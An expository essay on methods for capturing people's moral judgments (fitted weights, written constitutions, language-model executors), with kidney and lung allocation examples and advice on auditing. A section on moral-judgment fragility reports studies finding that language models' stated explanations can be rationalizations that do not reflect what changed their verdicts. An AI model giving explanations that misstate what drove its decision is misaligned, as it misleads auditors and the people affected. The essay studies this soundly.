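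Even if the cases people judged include former donors, their choices may not determine the weight on donation. Suppose the language model also proposes "has volunteered at a hospital", and every earlier donor had volunteered while nobody else had. The choices then determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 1.5, donation could account for all of it or none, so a donor like A who never volunteered could deserve 1.5 extra points or nothing. This problem grows as features are added, because a language model can name another fifty in seconds, but people have to judge cases in which those features vary separately.

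The remedy is to write new pairs in which donation varies independently of everything else and ask people to judge them. Choosing cases deliberately helps. When Movva and colleagues had only a few conversations per person, they gained more from choosing those whose answers differed most on the relevant feature than from choosing at random.

Meanwhile, A needs a decision, and leaving w at zero means ignoring the donation. The hospital could instead ask the language model for a provisional weight. If the model suggested that a donation should count for as much as five years of waiting, w would be 1.0, and P(A) would rise from 0.475 to 0.71. This weight is no better supported by people's judgments than a verdict from a language-model executor would be. Its advantage is that a committee can see it, object to it and replace it once people have judged enough cases.

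### Deciding what counts as an instance

Once the features have values, anyone can recompute the verdict, and nothing outside the list of features can affect it. The language model therefore influences the verdict mainly through those values.

In *Morality is Contextual*, researchers asked 101 people whether they would blame, support or remain neutral towards the characters in 300 short scenarios. They grouped scenarios about the same action that had drawn similar judgments, had a language model extract yes-or-no features of each group, and fitted weights to those features. The resulting model matched the majority's judgment about 60 per cent of the time. Language models asked directly matched it about 30 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing among three answers, so the baseline was very weak.

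In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The recorded features include "late at night" and "rural barn", which are in the text, and "armed attacker", which is unclear because the scenario doesn't mention the stranger having a weapon. Either the language model added a weapon or the armed attacker is the farmer, and these readings would normally have opposite effects on whether people blame him. Someone who sees only the feature's name and weight can't tell which reading produced the score.

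Movva and colleagues measured a related problem, how well a feature's description matches its values. The average correlation was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match, and about 20 of each dataset's 32 features had descriptions that passed their test. A feature's weight applies to the number that the autoencoder computes, which the description captures only roughly.

Misreadings affect the weights as well as the individual verdicts. Suppose the true weight of a donation is 1.5, but half the patients whom the language model marks as donors have only signed a donor register, which people give no weight. People would choose a real donor over an otherwise equal non-donor 82 per cent of the time, and someone who had only signed the register 50 per cent of the time, for an average of 66 per cent. The fitted weight would be about 0.66, so P(A) would be 0.64 instead of 0.80. A's donation gets too little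 weight because the language model misread other patients' notes, even though it read A's correctly.

Defenders of the combined design can reply that a feature's value is much easier to check than a whole verdict. The reply works well for a feature such as "has donated an organ", since two clerks could read a hundred sets of notes and compare their answers with the model's. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) proposes a similar separation for testing language models, which would have to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario and rate the importance of each.

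The reply is weaker for "has made a sacrifice for others", because the clerks may disagree with each other. The hospital could avoid this problem by using only narrow features, but it would lose the broad wording that lets a principle cover people nobody had thought of. A patient who ruined his health nursing a neighbour would then get no credit for it until a person or a language model added another feature.

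## How much data each method needs

The number of judgments a weight model needs depends on how many features it has, how those features interact, how closely they are correlated, and how noisy people's answers are.

### Counting the weights

With ten features, a plain weight model has ten weights. Letting every pair of features interact adds 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 weights, and letting every group of three interact adds 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120.

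| Features | Single weights | Pairs | Threes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 175 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,350 |

A model with 175 weights can generally reproduce any 175 verdicts exactly, even random ones, and has an even chance of fitting 350 random verdicts perfectly. A perfect fit to a few hundred cases would therefore be very weak evidence that such a model had learned anything. Researchers trained a neural network with over 3,000 parameters on Moral Machine choices, and its performance levelled off only above about 100,000 choices.

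Even with few weights, the estimates may be imprecise. The typical error in one weight is roughly

1 / √(N × P(A) × P(B) × s² × (1 − r²))

Here N is the number of choices, s is the typical difference between the two patients on that feature, and r² is the share of the variation in this difference that the other features account for. Suppose the choices are close, so that P(A) and P(B) are both about 0.5, and patients typically differ by one dependant. If the number of dependants is unrelated to the other features, 100 choices give an error of 0.2. An estimated weight of 0.50 could easily come from a true weight anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Halving the error takes 400 choices in total.

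Fitting weights takes more choices when features are correlated. If dependants and waiting time have a correlation of 0.9, r² is 0.81, and the hospital needs more than five times as many choices to get the same precision as with uncorrelated features.

Noise has a similar effect. If someone applies the same trade-offs half as consistently, their weights are half as large. The estimation error stays about the same size, so it doubles relative to the weights, and estimating the exchange rates equally well takes four times as many choices.

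Weight models can need fewer judgments from each person if they also use other people's judgments. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did this with group averages, which let them fit a respondent's weights to only eight judgments. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each person by a short list of weights on scoring functions that everybody shares, so a new person's choices only have to determine those weights.

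A language model can also reduce the number of weights to fit. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas described each option by 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices per person cannot determine that many weights, so they fitted only ten, one for each feature the language model had named, such as privacy or adherence to tradition. They also told some participants in words what the model had inferred from each choice and let them remove any inference they disagreed with. This raised accuracy on held-out moral choices by a further 4.5 percentage points. Letting participants change the strength of each inference instead added 2.3 points. Such corrections helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from.

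### Expectations as borrowed data

Inverse Constitutional AI can produce a usable constitution from a few dozen cases, and GPT-4o did no better with one written from 324 pairs than with one written from 65. The method needs few cases because the language model has already learned from its training text what people usually care about. The verdicts only have to narrow down the principles the model is likely to propose. If people answered with perfect consistency, and each case ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten cases would be enough to identify one principle out of 1,024.

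*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) makes the role of these expectations explicit. A language model proposes hypotheses in words, and the method scores each one by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the examples. For two competing principles, the calculation is:

odds after the verdicts = odds before × (0.8 / 0.2)^(k − m)

This assumes that people follow their principle 80 per cent of the time. Only cases where the two principles disagree affect the odds. Of the verdicts on those cases, k fit the first principle and m fit the second. If the language model gives the first principle a thousandth of the second's prior probability, the odds become about even once k exceeds m by five, since 4⁵ is 1,024. A lead of five should take about eight such cases if people do hold the first principle. If the first principle is familiar enough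 to get the same prior probability as the second, the odds are even without any cases.

Inverse Constitutional AI does not calculate these odds, but a principle that the discoverer never proposes effectively starts with odds of zero.

The comparison with weight models is also slightly unfair, because a plain list of principles doesn't include exchange rates, which take more cases to estimate precisely. Testing a constitution takes as many cases as testing a weight model. With 65 held-out pairs, the margin of error on reconstruction accuracy is about twelve points, and reducing it to five points takes nearly 400 pairs.

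Small samples are therefore most likely to be enough when people's values are familiar to the language model. Suppose a community gives priority to its elders, who have fewer years of life to gain from a transplant. Its verdicts would support "favour the patient who would gain fewer years of life", which seemed an odd reason to give the kidney to B. But a discoverer might propose "favour the patient who has waited longer". If older patients have usually waited longer, that principle would fit most of a small sample. The constitution would look well supported, but it would give the wrong verdict whenever a young patient had waited longest.

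Training can also make a model worse at recognizing unfamiliar values. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used everyday dilemmas with two options, each expressing one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained copies of three language models to favour one side. As training continued, the models became worse at following instructions to take the other side and at identifying which option expressed it. Most failures to follow the instruction occurred on questions where the model also misidentified the options. A model used as an annotator needs this ability to identify values, so it might misapply even a correctly written principle.

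Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, so their experiment doesn't show how serious the problem is in ordinary models. But *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions adapt poorly to examples in their prompts, while models without that training adapt well. Adding cases to a prompt may therefore correct a model's expectations less than the formula suggests.

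### People who change their answers

Inconsistency in people's answers limits how closely a model's verdicts can match them, however many judgments the model has. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and their features reordered to make them harder to recognize. The table gives the results for the 52 people in the larger of two studies.

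| Repeated comparison | Answers favouring the more popular patient | How often people gave their own usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, first | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy, second | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy, third | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Close, first | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Close, second | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Close, third | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time in close cases and at most 1 per cent of the time in easy ones. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 per cent for controversial cases across both studies, but its tables give about 10 to 14.) Misclicks probably don't explain this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, and were less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

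Suppose someone is shown the same case repeatedly and gives the kidney to B in 86 per cent of sessions. Neither a weight model nor a constitution can predict which sessions will be the exceptions, so the most accurate prediction is B every time, which is right 86 per cent of the time. If half the test cases are close ones like this and half are easy ones that the person always answers the same way, the limit is about 93 per cent. The plain weight models that Cousins and colleagues fitted to kidney choices were about 90 per cent accurate, so a better method may have little left to gain on familiar cases.

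The limit is lower for a model that gives everybody the same verdict. In the second close comparison, the more popular patient got 52.9 per cent of the answers, so a single verdict can match at most that share.

Close cases also reveal the most about people's trade-offs, so a hospital cannot avoid the problem by asking only easy questions. Choosing each question based on earlier answers can reduce the number needed. In simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), this helped when preferences varied slightly, but could do worse than choosing questions at random when preferences were very unstable.

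Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on an average of 79.6 per cent of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 73.4 per cent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having too little data. When the researchers simulated respondents who always applied the same strict ranking of the five features, models fitted to their separate sessions agreed on only 88.6 per cent of comparisons, so sixty perfectly consistent answers were not enough to determine even a simple rule.

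A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range of instability. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and they changed their answers to repeated comparisons about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. A small neural network fitted to each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In most tests of the least stable group, errors also increased with time since training.

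If the changes are noise, asking the same question several times helps. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will give it in at least two of three sessions about 95 per cent of the time. But if a person has reconsidered and changed their mind, the majority of their answers may reflect an opinion they no longer hold. Researchers can seldom tell from the choices alone whether a different answer is noise or a change of mind.

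### How much a written summary keeps

A person's earlier judgments can go straight into a language model's prompt as examples, or the model can first summarize them. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much the summary loses. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a "value profile", a description of the values that might explain them. A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers compared its predictions with those it made from the ratings themselves and from no information about the person:

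share kept = (L₀ − L_profile) / (L₀ − L_examples)

Each L is a prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answer the person chose. If the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with examples and 0.93 with a profile, the profile has kept 70 per cent of the useful information in the examples. The best profiles kept more than 70 per cent on all four large datasets. They usually predicted better than demographic facts such as age and religion, but not as well as the original examples.

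This is encouraging for written principles, but only one of the four datasets, ValuePrism, is about moral judgments, and it has no human raters. Its 4,500 "raters" are values, rights and duties, such as a right to privacy, and each rating records how one of them bears on a situation. The results for real people come from datasets on political opinions, hate speech and toxic language. Sorensen and colleagues also fine-tuned the second model on thousands of ratings from other raters, so a short profile was enough only because the model had already learned to use such profiles.

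For political opinions and toxicity, assigning each person to one of eight profiles predicted their judgments about as well as writing a profile for each person. Choosing the best of the eight for a new person takes far fewer judgments than writing a profile from scratch. Assigning people to shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and ValuePrism. Sorensen and colleagues also expect profiles to do worse for people whose values are seldom expressed in ordinary language.

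A brief search found no study that compares examples, written principles and fitted weights on the same people's moral judgments. The nearest comparison, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), concerns personalized text. It tested all three kinds of method on the same users, including one that infers a written persona, and scored the selected texts from 0 to 1 by how closely their wording matched a reference. The method that used labelled examples scored highest on all three datasets, but only by about 0.005. Giving each user somebody else's examples or fitted weights changed the trained methods' scores by at most 0.0008. The lead therefore probably had little to do with knowing the individual user, and data like these can't show which method learns most from a person's choices.

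*PREFER* (2026), which studied summaries of product reviews, found evidence in favour of fitted weights. A method that kept an explicit list of each user's preferences did better than a language model that received the user's recent feedback in its prompt. The language model, Gemma-3-4B, was small, so a larger one might have made better use of the feedback.

### Dilemmas the model has already read

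Language models may seem to need fewer judgments than they do because their training data included the answers. Researchers have published many moral dilemmas with people's responses, and *SimBench* (2025) includes three trolley problems with an average of 17,720 human responses each. Freedman and colleagues published their estimated scores for eight kinds of kidney patient in 2020. If a language model extracts a constitution from thirty choices between those patients and then predicts the remaining choices, it may be relying on the published scores as well as the thirty choices.

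Most direct evidence of memorization comes from other kinds of test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four psychological questionnaires and found that they could recall questions and scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on ethics exam questions fell by 19.8 percentage points when the wording changed, compared with 2.1 points for history. The ethics questions have correct answers, so the result may not apply to dilemmas on which people disagree.

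*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) recast the trolley problem as an aeroplane crash, and most models gave answers inconsistent with their answers to the classic version. Memorization could explain this, since a model's training data may include hundreds of discussions of the trolley version and none of the aeroplane version. But people's answers also depend on how a dilemma is described, so the inconsistency alone doesn't prove memorization.

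*Machine Psychology* (2023) recommends tests that models cannot have seen, and notes that cases generated by a program are less likely to have appeared in training data. New cases prevent a model from recalling the answer to a particular dilemma, but not from recalling a general finding, such as that people prefer to save the young. Researchers should therefore also measure how well the model predicts people's judgments when it is given none as examples.

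A hospital that only wants good predictions may not mind if they come partly from published results. Those results are legitimate evidence about people in general, and a weight model could also use them as starting values for its weights. But if they came from a different population, the hospital still needs enough local judgments to show where its own patients and staff judge differently.

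## What a reader can understand and an auditor can check

Weights or principles are interpretable only if a person who has read them can predict verdicts as well as understand known ones. They are auditable only if an outsider can reproduce a verdict, trace it to its grounds, contest it and check what an amendment would change.

A method can be interpretable or auditable without being both. A weight model with 500 features is auditable but barely interpretable, because anyone with a computer can recompute a score and list what each feature contributed, but no reader could remember 500 weights well enough to predict a close verdict. If a committee follows the single rule "Favour the patient who has waited longer" but keeps no record of how it measured each wait, its decisions are easy to understand but hard to audit.

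An explanation written after the verdict doesn't guarantee that a reader can understand the decision or that an auditor can check it. Keswani and colleagues distinguish interpretable models, whose decisions people can follow and evaluate, from methods that generate explanations afterwards, mainly for models too complex to follow. A language model that picks patient B and then cites waiting time may have picked B for some other reason.

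### A published formula for lungs

Since early 2023, the United States has ranked patients for donated lungs with a weighted scoring formula that anyone can look up. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes US transplant policy, based the weights partly on people's judgments. OPTN (2020) reports an exercise in which community members compared the score's aims in pairs, such as medical urgency against survival after a transplant. According to Valapour and colleagues, analyses of such preferences produced initial weights for some parts of the score, but the committee in charge wanted simulations before it weighted urgency, survival and distance.

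The *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, which the federal Health Resources and Services Administration updated in May 2026, gives the whole calculation. Each patient gets a rating between 0 and 100 per cent on each of eight attributes. The score is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by its weight, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. One of the guide's examples is a 69-year-old who has donated an organ.

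| Attribute | Weight | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over the next year without a transplant (less is better) | 23.6111 | 13.69% | 3.2324 |
| Expected survival over five years with a transplant | 23.6111 | 69.55% | 16.4215 |
| Blood type that limits the choice of donors | 4.7222 | 44.76% | 2.1138 |
| Antibodies that limit the choice of donors | 4.7222 | 9.51% | 0.4491 |
| Height that limits the choice of donors | 4.7222 | 18.23% | 0.8609 |
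| Under 18 when listed | 18.8889 | 0% | 0 |
| Has donated an organ | 4.7222 | 100% | 4.7222 |
| Nearness to the donor's hospital | 15.0000 | 85.93% | 12.8895 |
| Total | 99.9999 | | 40.6894 |

A past kidney donation like patient A's earns the full 4.7222 points, and anyone can confirm the total with a calculator. Checking a real patient's score also requires their medical record.

The score is easier to audit than to interpret. Another patient in the guide, a 16-year-old, would probably live for 347 of the next 365 days without a transplant, while the 69-year-old would probably live for only 200. Yet the teenager scores 67.64 and ranks far higher, which someone who had only glanced at the weights might not expect. The breakdown explains the ranking, since the teenager gets 18.89 points for age and another 9.39 for antibodies and height that rule out nearly all donors.

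A published ranking also makes departures from it visible. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) reports that HRSA found a rise in lungs that went to patients out of ranked order. OPTN's board blamed this partly on the difficulty of arranging transplants over long distances. In November 2025, the board voted to raise the weight on nearness from 10 to 15 and to cut the other seven weights in proportion. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026 and lapse after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them.

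In May 2026, patients and doctors objected on the comment page for OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. A transplant recipient wrote that the board had taken five points from categories describing a patient's medical condition, and two directors of a Florida transplant programme wrote that the points had come from medical urgency. Anyone can check these claims against the published weights. Urgency, measured by expected survival without a transplant, and survival after a transplant each lost 1.39 of the five points. Being under 18 lost 1.11, and the other four attributes lost 0.28 each.

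The objectors overstated where the points came from, but their worry about deaths has some support. Valapour and colleagues simulated six versions of the score before OPTN adopted it. Deaths on the waiting list were 36 to 47 per cent lower in the simulations than under the older system, Physician's Weekly reported, and the reduction was larger when nearness had less weight. The simulations used patients from 2018 and 2019 and did not test the 2025 amendment.

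### Three ways to misread a weight

A weight can mislead a reader because of its scale. The two survival estimates in the lung score have equal weights, which seems to mean that they matter equally. But a weight gives only the largest number of points an attribute can add. How quickly a patient collects those points depends on the rating curve. For survival after a transplant the curve is a straight line, so 30 more expected days add 0.39 points to anybody's score. For survival without a transplant, the formula is:

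rating = (25^(1 − days/365) − 1) / 24

Here "days" is the number of days the patient would probably live during the next year. A patient gains 0.30 points if this estimate falls from 365 to 335 days, and 5.72 points if it falls from 30 to 0. So although the two attributes have equal weights, 30 days can count for slightly less on this attribute than on the other, or for almost fifteen times as much.

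The 2025 amendment is an even better example. The board raised the weight on nearness by half, but it also replaced the rating curve. Before the amendment, a patient at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got 2.81 fewer points than a patient 40 miles away. Under the amendment, the difference is 11.01 points, nearly four times as large.

This matters to people who have donated an organ. Under the old formulas, a past donor listed within about 1,650 nautical miles of the lungs would rank ahead of an otherwise identical patient who had never donated and was listed 40 nautical miles away. Under the new one, the limit is about 580 nautical miles. OPTN announced the new curve together with the new weight, but someone comparing only the two tables of weights would miss most of the change.

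Correlated features cause a different misreading, because people's choices may determine only the sum of the features' weights. If the hospital added years on dialysis to its kidney model, and nearly every patient had spent as long on dialysis as on the waiting list, the fitted weights could be 0.30 per year of waiting and −0.10 per year of dialysis. A reader might then conclude that people give patients lower priority for time on dialysis, although weights of 0.10 for both features would predict almost the same choices.

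The lung score uses several measurements in both survival estimates, including age, walking distance and creatinine, a sign of how well the kidneys work. Being older raises the estimated risk of dying while waiting, which adds points. It also affects the estimate of survival after a transplant, where the two Florida directors say older patients lose out. A reader therefore can't find the effect of age in any single number in the table of weights.

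A recorded feature can also stand in for one that nobody recorded. Patients waiting for a lung transplant get points for height because donated lungs have to fit the chest, and very short patients in particular have few suitable donors. HRSA explains that height is a proxy for chest cavity size, so a careful reader won't take the weight as a judgment about short people.

Fitted weights come without such a note. Suppose the people who judged the hospital's cases knew how ill each patient was, but the hospital recorded only waiting time. They give 0.10 points for each year of waiting and 0.20 for each step on a scale of illness, and patients are typically half a step more ill for every year they have waited. The fitted weight on waiting would be roughly:

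0.10 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.20

Half of the fitted weight on waiting time reflects illness, so a patient who had waited ten years in stable health would get twice as many points for the wait as the people who made the judgments would want to give.

### Principles are easy to contest and easy to overread

Most people can object to a written principle without knowing any statistics. For example, someone who reads "Favour the patient who has dependants over one who has none" can object that it is unfair to people without children. A weight of 0.50 on dependants represents a similar preference, but readers have to compare it with the other weights to know how strong it is.

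People do contest weights that are published with an explanation, as the lung patients did. They could also object more specifically because they knew how many points had moved. If the constitution gives no amounts, nobody can object that a dependant shouldn't count for five years of life.

Clifford and colleagues warn that a constitution is "easy to overread". They had two language models, DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini, each extract a constitution from the same PRISM data. When a language model applied the two constitutions, they reproduced 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of held-out choices. DeepSeek's principles favoured answers that show understanding of the user's concern or consider personal relationships. GPT-4o-mini's favoured answers that invite the user to say more, recommend regular maintenance or give advice about cash flow. Two people who each read a different list would form quite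 different ideas of what the participants valued.

Clifford and colleagues picked these two constitutions because their accuracies matched closely, so the example doesn't show how often such matches occur. Despite their equal accuracy, the two could both be right on as few as 32 per cent of the choices. Much of each executor's accuracy may also have come from its own preferences, in which case neither constitution explains the choices.

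In the kidney example, the executor might choose B even without the principle on waiting. It might also choose A if the hospital described the same case differently.

### How wording and prompts alter verdicts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often such differences change a language model's verdict. They collected 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways that were meant to leave the underlying conflict alone. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or answered that they needed more information.

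The researchers also changed the prompt but not the dilemma. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system message (a separate field for standing instructions), or sent the dilemma with no instructions.

| Change | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits | Adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Attempts to persuade | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
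| Viewpoint | Retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Asking for the explanation first | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | Moving them to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions | Sending only the dilemma | 55.0% |

For comparison, the researchers ran the original prompt three times. On average, a model gave at least one different verdict in 8.3 per cent of dilemmas, and the researchers conclude that small edits change verdicts no more often than chance does. But this baseline is too high, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one. If usually only one of the three runs differs, a single run departs from the majority in only about 3 per cent of dilemmas. Small edits therefore probably did change some verdicts, though not many.

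The figure for viewpoint is well above chance, but viewpoint may not account for all of it. The researchers changed both the story and the labels the models had to choose from. In the original version, the label that cleared the narrator also blamed the other party. In a first-person version, the corresponding label said only that the narrator was not in the wrong. Some verdicts may have changed because the labels had slightly different meanings.

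The figures for prompts come from 100 unaltered dilemmas, chosen so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. Normally, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and these are the most stable. The sample therefore contains unusually many dilemmas with less stable verdicts, and the study's claim that prompts matter more than anything else is weaker than the table suggests. The figure of 55 per cent is the least certain, because another language model converted free-form advice into verdicts. That model matched two human raters only 48 and 56 per cent of the time, although it did much better on the simpler question of whether the advice blamed the narrator.

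Even with these reservations, the effects are large enough to matter. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when a prompt was repeated, giving the same verdict all three times in 96 per cent of dilemmas. Yet moving its instructions to the system message changed 39 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 11 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rerunning a prompt is therefore a poor test of whether a verdict depends on the prompt.

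Of the verdict changes caused by rewriting the dilemma, 58 per cent moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or the other way round. With the standard prompt, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38 per cent of cases. Without instructions, they did so in 9 per cent of cases and mostly gave supportive advice.

Some changes were reasonable, since a sensible judge may well assign more blame if a narrator adds that "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way". The study also did not ask people to judge the rewritten dilemmas, and they might react to a change of viewpoint too.

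One dilemma shows why a reader can't tell from a model's explanation what caused its verdict. A man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which had given her severe anxiety before. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation was that he was being paternalistic, and DeepSeek V3's was that he had failed to respect her autonomy. His behaviour was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the change. The researchers regard such explanations as rationalizations of a verdict. The wider evidence for this is indirect, since it mainly shows that the explanations became more confident or more hesitant as the framing changed.

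Four models that reason step by step were not clearly more stable, and 19.4 per cent of their verdicts changed. Their verdicts agreed across prompts 38 per cent of the time when their reasoning included double-checking under every prompt, and 76 per cent of the time when it never did. Hard dilemmas probably cause both the double-checking and the disagreement. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more stable. None of them had a constitution to apply, so the results can help an auditor decide what to vary, but they don't measure how often a hospital's verdicts would change.

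### Auditing a constitution

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the hospital's constitution produced its verdicts. The auditor has the hospital's 100 pairs of patients and the constitution's three principles, which cover years of life gained, waiting time and dependants.

The record should include each language model's version and settings, the full instructions and where they were placed, the order of the principles and patients, and the text of each case. The auditor then reruns everything unchanged. Any difference in the verdicts is noise, and later tests have to find differences larger than that. If the company that runs the model has withdrawn that version, nobody can reproduce the verdicts, even if the principles are clear.

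An auditor can have the executor judge the same pairs without the constitution's principles. If nearly all the verdicts stay the same, the principles made little difference, and patients who read them will learn little about why they did or did not get a kidney. Running the executor with an irrelevant constitution of the same length is a useful second comparison.

An auditor can test whether a principle affects the verdicts by deleting it and rerunning the system. Suppose 8 verdicts in 100 change when the system is rerun with the same principles. If deleting the principle on dependants changes 10, it probably had little effect, but if the deletion changes 30, the principle mattered. When a deletion changes no more verdicts than an ordinary rerun, another principle may have the same effect, so the auditor should also delete principles in pairs. Or the language model may favour patients with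 dependants even without the principle. To find out, the auditor can reverse the principle, so that it favours patients without dependants, and check whether the verdicts change to match. The auditor can also test a proposed amendment by comparing the verdicts with and without it.

An auditor can test whether the principles are clearly worded by having a different language model vote on the same principles and cases. If the two models disagree more often than the first disagrees with itself when it repeats the work, the wording leaves room for interpretation. The auditor should compare the votes separately on whether a principle applies and on which patient it favours. In Clifford and colleagues' data, two models agreed 82.8 per cent of the time on whether an original principle applied, and one model agreed with itself 87.0 per cent of the time. The gap was wider for which patient the principle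 favoured.

The auditor keeps the votes fixed and changes the executor, replacing the language model with a majority count and then with a ranking. If the verdict in a case changes, the constitution doesn't settle how to resolve the conflict in that case. This happens with Patient B. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging unstable examples for people to examine, and the hospital could use these examples to decide which trade-offs to write down.

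An auditor can change one detail of a case and check whether the change affects the verdict as it should. If B had waited one year instead of five, the principle on waiting would favour A, and a majority count would give A the kidney. The verdict should stay the same if the auditor only lists B first or retells the case in the first person. If it changes anyway, something outside the constitution affected it. The auditor can test explanations in the same way. If the executor's explanation for choosing B cites B's dependant, but the executor still chooses B when there is no dependant, the dependant wasn't needed for the verdict.

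The hospital can run matching tests on its weight model, which gives A 2.4 points and B 2.5.

| Test of the constitution | Matching test of the weight model | Result for patients A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Record the model and prompts | Record the features, their coding, the weights and the choices used for fitting | Anyone who repeats the sum gets 2.4 and 2.5 |
| Run without the constitution | Set every weight to zero | P(A) is 0.5, a coin toss |
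| Delete one principle | Delete one feature | Without dependants, A leads by 2.4 to 2.0 |
| Swap the annotator | Have another clerk record the cases | If the clerk doesn't count B's adult sister as a dependant, A leads by 2.4 to 2.0 |
| Swap the executor | Fit another kind of model to the same choices | With the five-year threshold used earlier, B leads by 2.5 to 2.0 |
| Alter one fact | Change one number | If B had waited four years, A leads by 2.4 to 2.3 |

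Most of these tests need only one calculation, because the formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Deleting a feature needs more care. Removing it while keeping the other weights fixed shows whether the published verdict depended on it, as B's did. Refitting the remaining weights shows how well the hospital could predict people's choices without that feature. If patients with dependants have usually waited longer, the weight on waiting will rise to make up for the missing feature, and accuracy may hardly fall. An auditor who saw only the refitted model might conclude that having dependants never mattered, even though it determined who got the kidney.
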